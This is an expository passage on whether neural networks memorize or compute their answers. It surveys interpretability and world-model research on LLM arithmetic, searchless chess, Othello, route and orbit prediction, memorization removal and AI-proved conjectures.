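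A preference for simple functions can also make networks less likely to learn world models. In the seven-bit task, the function that trained networks learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. An agent trained only in mazes without loops might learn the left-wall rule instead of a map.

These experiments also classify networks by their answers, so a function's volume includes every parameter setting that produces those answers, whatever the mechanism. For addition modulo 113, it includes the settings that compute the sum by rotation and any that store the complete table, so a large volume wouldn't show which mechanism to expect.

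## Stored answers and computed answers in large trained models

A language model with 8 billion parameters has no room for a table of every possible three-token prompt. It does have room for a great many smaller tables, and it may answer some questions from those and work out the rest. Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to find out which it does:

| Method | What researchers do | What success shows | What stays open |
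|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple function to read a fact from the network's activity | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention | Change the activity or weights and watch the output | The changed part affects the answer | How that part works |
| Altered problem | Change a detail, or force the network off its usual path | The answer depends on the right details | What mechanism responds to them |
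| New problem | Use inputs that were not in the training data | No stored row supplied the answer | What did supply it |

The structural claim needs at least the first two, because it concerns both what an agent represents and what it uses.

### How language models add

A language model could add two numbers below 100 by looking up stored answers. There are 10,000 pairs, and their answers take about 76,000 bits, which 21,000 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with billions of parameters has room for this table, so its capacity doesn't show whether it looks up the answers or computes them.

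Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second path contains a real lookup table, the addition table for single digits. But many tasks share its rows. The row for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When researchers swapped this row for the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a table of the kind in Levesque's Book B, a small part of a method that covers far more cases than the table has rows. (Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn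 to do at school. Its own account is not good evidence of how it adds.)

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a much larger collection of narrow rules in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and a rule for even first numbers also applies. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer, 158, gets the highest total.

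The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In one model, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from those matched to several rules that fit a problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

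Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. The rule for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, unlike a row in a table of answers. But the models also fail on scattered problems, which a robust algorithm wouldn't do. A shortage of rules doesn't explain these failures, because the problems that the model got wrong matched more rules on average than those it got right. However, the rules gave the right answer less total support on the problems it got wrong.

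Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and described something closer to a single algorithm. The models represent each number on a kind of helix. The number's position along a line gives its size, and its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give remainders, such as the last digit. In GPT-J, middle layers combine the two numbers' helices into a helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into the answer. This resembles the rotation method that small transformers learn for modular addition.

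To test this, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number with a nine-part fit of the helix for the right number. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real activity for the right number. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so they inferred that the model uses trigonometry there from the step's inputs and outputs. The helix also explained less about some other tasks, such as integer division, than a general-purpose fit of the same size.

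These accounts all describe parts that many sums share, and none describes a table with a row for each pair of numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also describes slow waves that approximate the size of the answer and fast waves that determine properties such as whether it is even. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to results ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10, so many of the narrow rules could be readings of the helix. Researchers still dispute whether the parts form a single algorithm. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the sums right and Llama3.1-8B gets 98%, whereas an exact rotation method would get them all right. These models are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may add differently.

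### Chess without search

Chess programs usually search through many possible continuations before choosing a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play without search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million online games. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it scores each legal move once and chooses the one with the highest score.

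Against humans on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the values. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on. Ratings earned against humans and against programs may also not be comparable.

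The network is too small to be a table of its training data. Each value falls into one of 128 ranges, so the full list of values takes about 107 billion bits before compression. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could hold less than 1% of that, and even using all 32 bits of every parameter, it could hold only 8%.

Ruoss and colleagues also checked how many test positions had appeared in training. Of the positions from ordinary games, 14.7% had appeared, and most of these came from openings. In a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared, and the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Even if it solved every puzzle whose starting position it had seen, it must also have solved about 95% of the others.

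This check counts only exact matches, so a system that copied the answer from the most similar stored position would also pass it. Such a system would do badly in chess, where one pawn can reverse the value of a move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example from a related network. The network advances one of its own pawns to trap a rook when a white pawn is on a particular square, but not when that white pawn is missing.

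The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When it is winning easily, many moves fall into the top range, and it may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to add checks outside the network for both problems.

The network also relies on another program to list the legal moves. When it scored every conceivable move instead, its highest-scoring move was legal in only 0.5% of test positions, because it was never trained on illegal moves and so didn't learn to score them low. A version trained to output the best move directly chose a legal one 99.5% of the time. A network can therefore play at grandmaster level even though its scores don't distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

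The results support only the conclusion that the network approximates the output of Stockfish's search. Ruoss and colleagues interpret them more strongly, as showing that a transformer can learn an approximate version of the search-based algorithm itself. Like a Q-learning table, the network gives the value of each move and doesn't output the position that follows. It might look ahead internally or it might recognize patterns, and its rating is consistent with either.

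### Othello networks

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a sequence predictor comes from Othello, a two-player game played with discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves to predict the next one, and probes could read the state of the board from the networks' activity. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), later researchers argued that the information these probes read affects the networks' predictions, while another group found that the networks' model of the game is fragmented.

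That second finding comes from a 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which found many local rules instead of one coherent model. One such rule might mark a square as legal if the disc to its right belongs to the opponent and the next one along belongs to the player. The two findings are compatible, because a network can work out the board with hundreds of local rules and still use the result, just as the language models use the sums that their narrow rules produce. But such a network may have no single procedure for updating the board after a move, and its rules may fail in unusual positions.

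Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 on a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The same paper therefore proposes two stricter tests. After two openings that lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations. After openings that lead to different positions, it should recognise which continuations are legal from one but not the other. An Othello network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both. When the researchers forced the second network off its preferred moves, it failed immediately, though the two networks had scored about equally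 on probes and ordinary next-move tests. Both stricter tests measure only behaviour, so a complete and correct lookup table would pass them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and looked at the labels it gave to other games. If the network represents games by their boards, it should give the same label to games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this, no better than one with no Othello training (0.71). On giving different labels to different boards, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84.

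Part of the explanation is that the networks treated different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. As with MuZero, the training objective determined how much information the networks kept, which here was about as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

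### Streets and orbits

The Manhattan experiments show how much the training data matters. Besides the network trained on random walks, the researchers trained one on exact shortest routes and another on shortest routes that varied as if with traffic. The table includes each network's scores out of 1 on the two stricter tests, and the share of rides it completed when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

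| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Rides completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of the trips tested, none of which were in its training data, so it is not a table of trips. But a few forced turns made most of its rides fail, even though a probe could usually read its location. Neither its success on new trips nor the probe result established that it had a usable map.

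The stricter tests count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so a network with an accurate map fails if it gives slightly too much probability to a wrong turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method that avoids them. The network trained on random walks scored only 0.50, but Beckmann and colleagues later found a faithful map inside it.

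The gap between performance and consistency also appeared in general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of same continuations.

Vafa and colleagues found an even wider gap with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows from Newton's law:

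F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

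Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe of the symbols' representations recovered 86% of the variation in position, too little to calculate distances accurately.

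Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the result was the reverse. Simple mechanics explains why. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

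next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given two positions has to compute something close to the acceleration, and therefore the force, while one given 100 can fit a curve and extend it. The curve-fitting networks made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour them.

Fitting an ellipse is one computation that works for orbits the network has never seen, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe such curve-fitting as effectively memorizing the training distribution. The difference between fitting ellipses and computing forces becomes important when something disturbs the orbit. Just after a spacecraft fires its engine, most of its last 100 positions belong to the old ellipse, and extending that ellipse gives the wrong answer. A network that computes forces from two positions recovers as soon as both come after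 the burn. An agent's actions disturb its surroundings in the same way. However, these networks predict without acting, and the evidence about forces and ellipses comes from probes, which show what information is present but not how the networks use it.

### Removing what a model has memorized

If a model kept memorized text and general skills in different weights, researchers could remove one and leave the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tries to remove memorized text using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss changes as its weights move. One example is a list of numbers that rises by ten, from 037 to 147. The original and edited models both continued the list to 197, then wrote 008. The original followed this with 018, 028 and 038, while the edited model wrote 019, 029 and 039, still adding ten at most steps. In another example,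 the original completed an advertisement with a stock phrase, and the edited model wrote a different but fluent sentence. A rival editing method left the model repeating the word "measure" on some prompts.

An edit like this is an intervention, and it shows that exact recall can depend on weights that fluent writing doesn't need. Memorization won't always be so easy to separate from other abilities. In the networks that Liu and Lu trained on addition with wrong answers mixed in, the same neurons apparently applied the addition rule and stored the wrong answers.

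Curvature is also a limited way to detect memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures how sharply the loss changes as the image changes. When this measure starts to differ between training images and held-out ones, the model is beginning to memorize. But the measure doesn't reflect how many copies of a particular image there are. To assess a single image's effect on the model, the paper considers how the loss on that image would change if it were removed from the training data, which is close to Feldman's definition of memorization.

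### Proofs that nobody had written

An open mathematical problem is the clearest case of a question with no stored answer, because nobody has written the answer down. In 2026, AI systems proved several open conjectures.

A pure table has no row for such a problem. If it returned random text, it would almost never produce a valid proof, and if it returned the proof of the most similar known theorem, it would prove the wrong thing. One success is enough for this argument, even if many failed attempts went unreported. The models could still have retrieved much of what they used, such as definitions, known theorems and standard techniques. But selecting and combining these for a new problem is computation, and a system that can do this for many problems isn't storing a separate answer for each.

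The proofs don't show what kind of computation produced them. The model might predict where each line of argument leads before writing it down, which would be something like a world model for mathematics. It might apply a great many narrow rules about which step tends to follow which, as smaller models do in arithmetic. Or the system might generate many attempts and keep those that pass a check. It would then find out where a step leads by checking it rather than predicting it, much as Brooks's robots sensed the world instead of relying on an internal model of it. All three could produce an identical proof, so telling them apart would take probes and interventions on a model while it is working on one.
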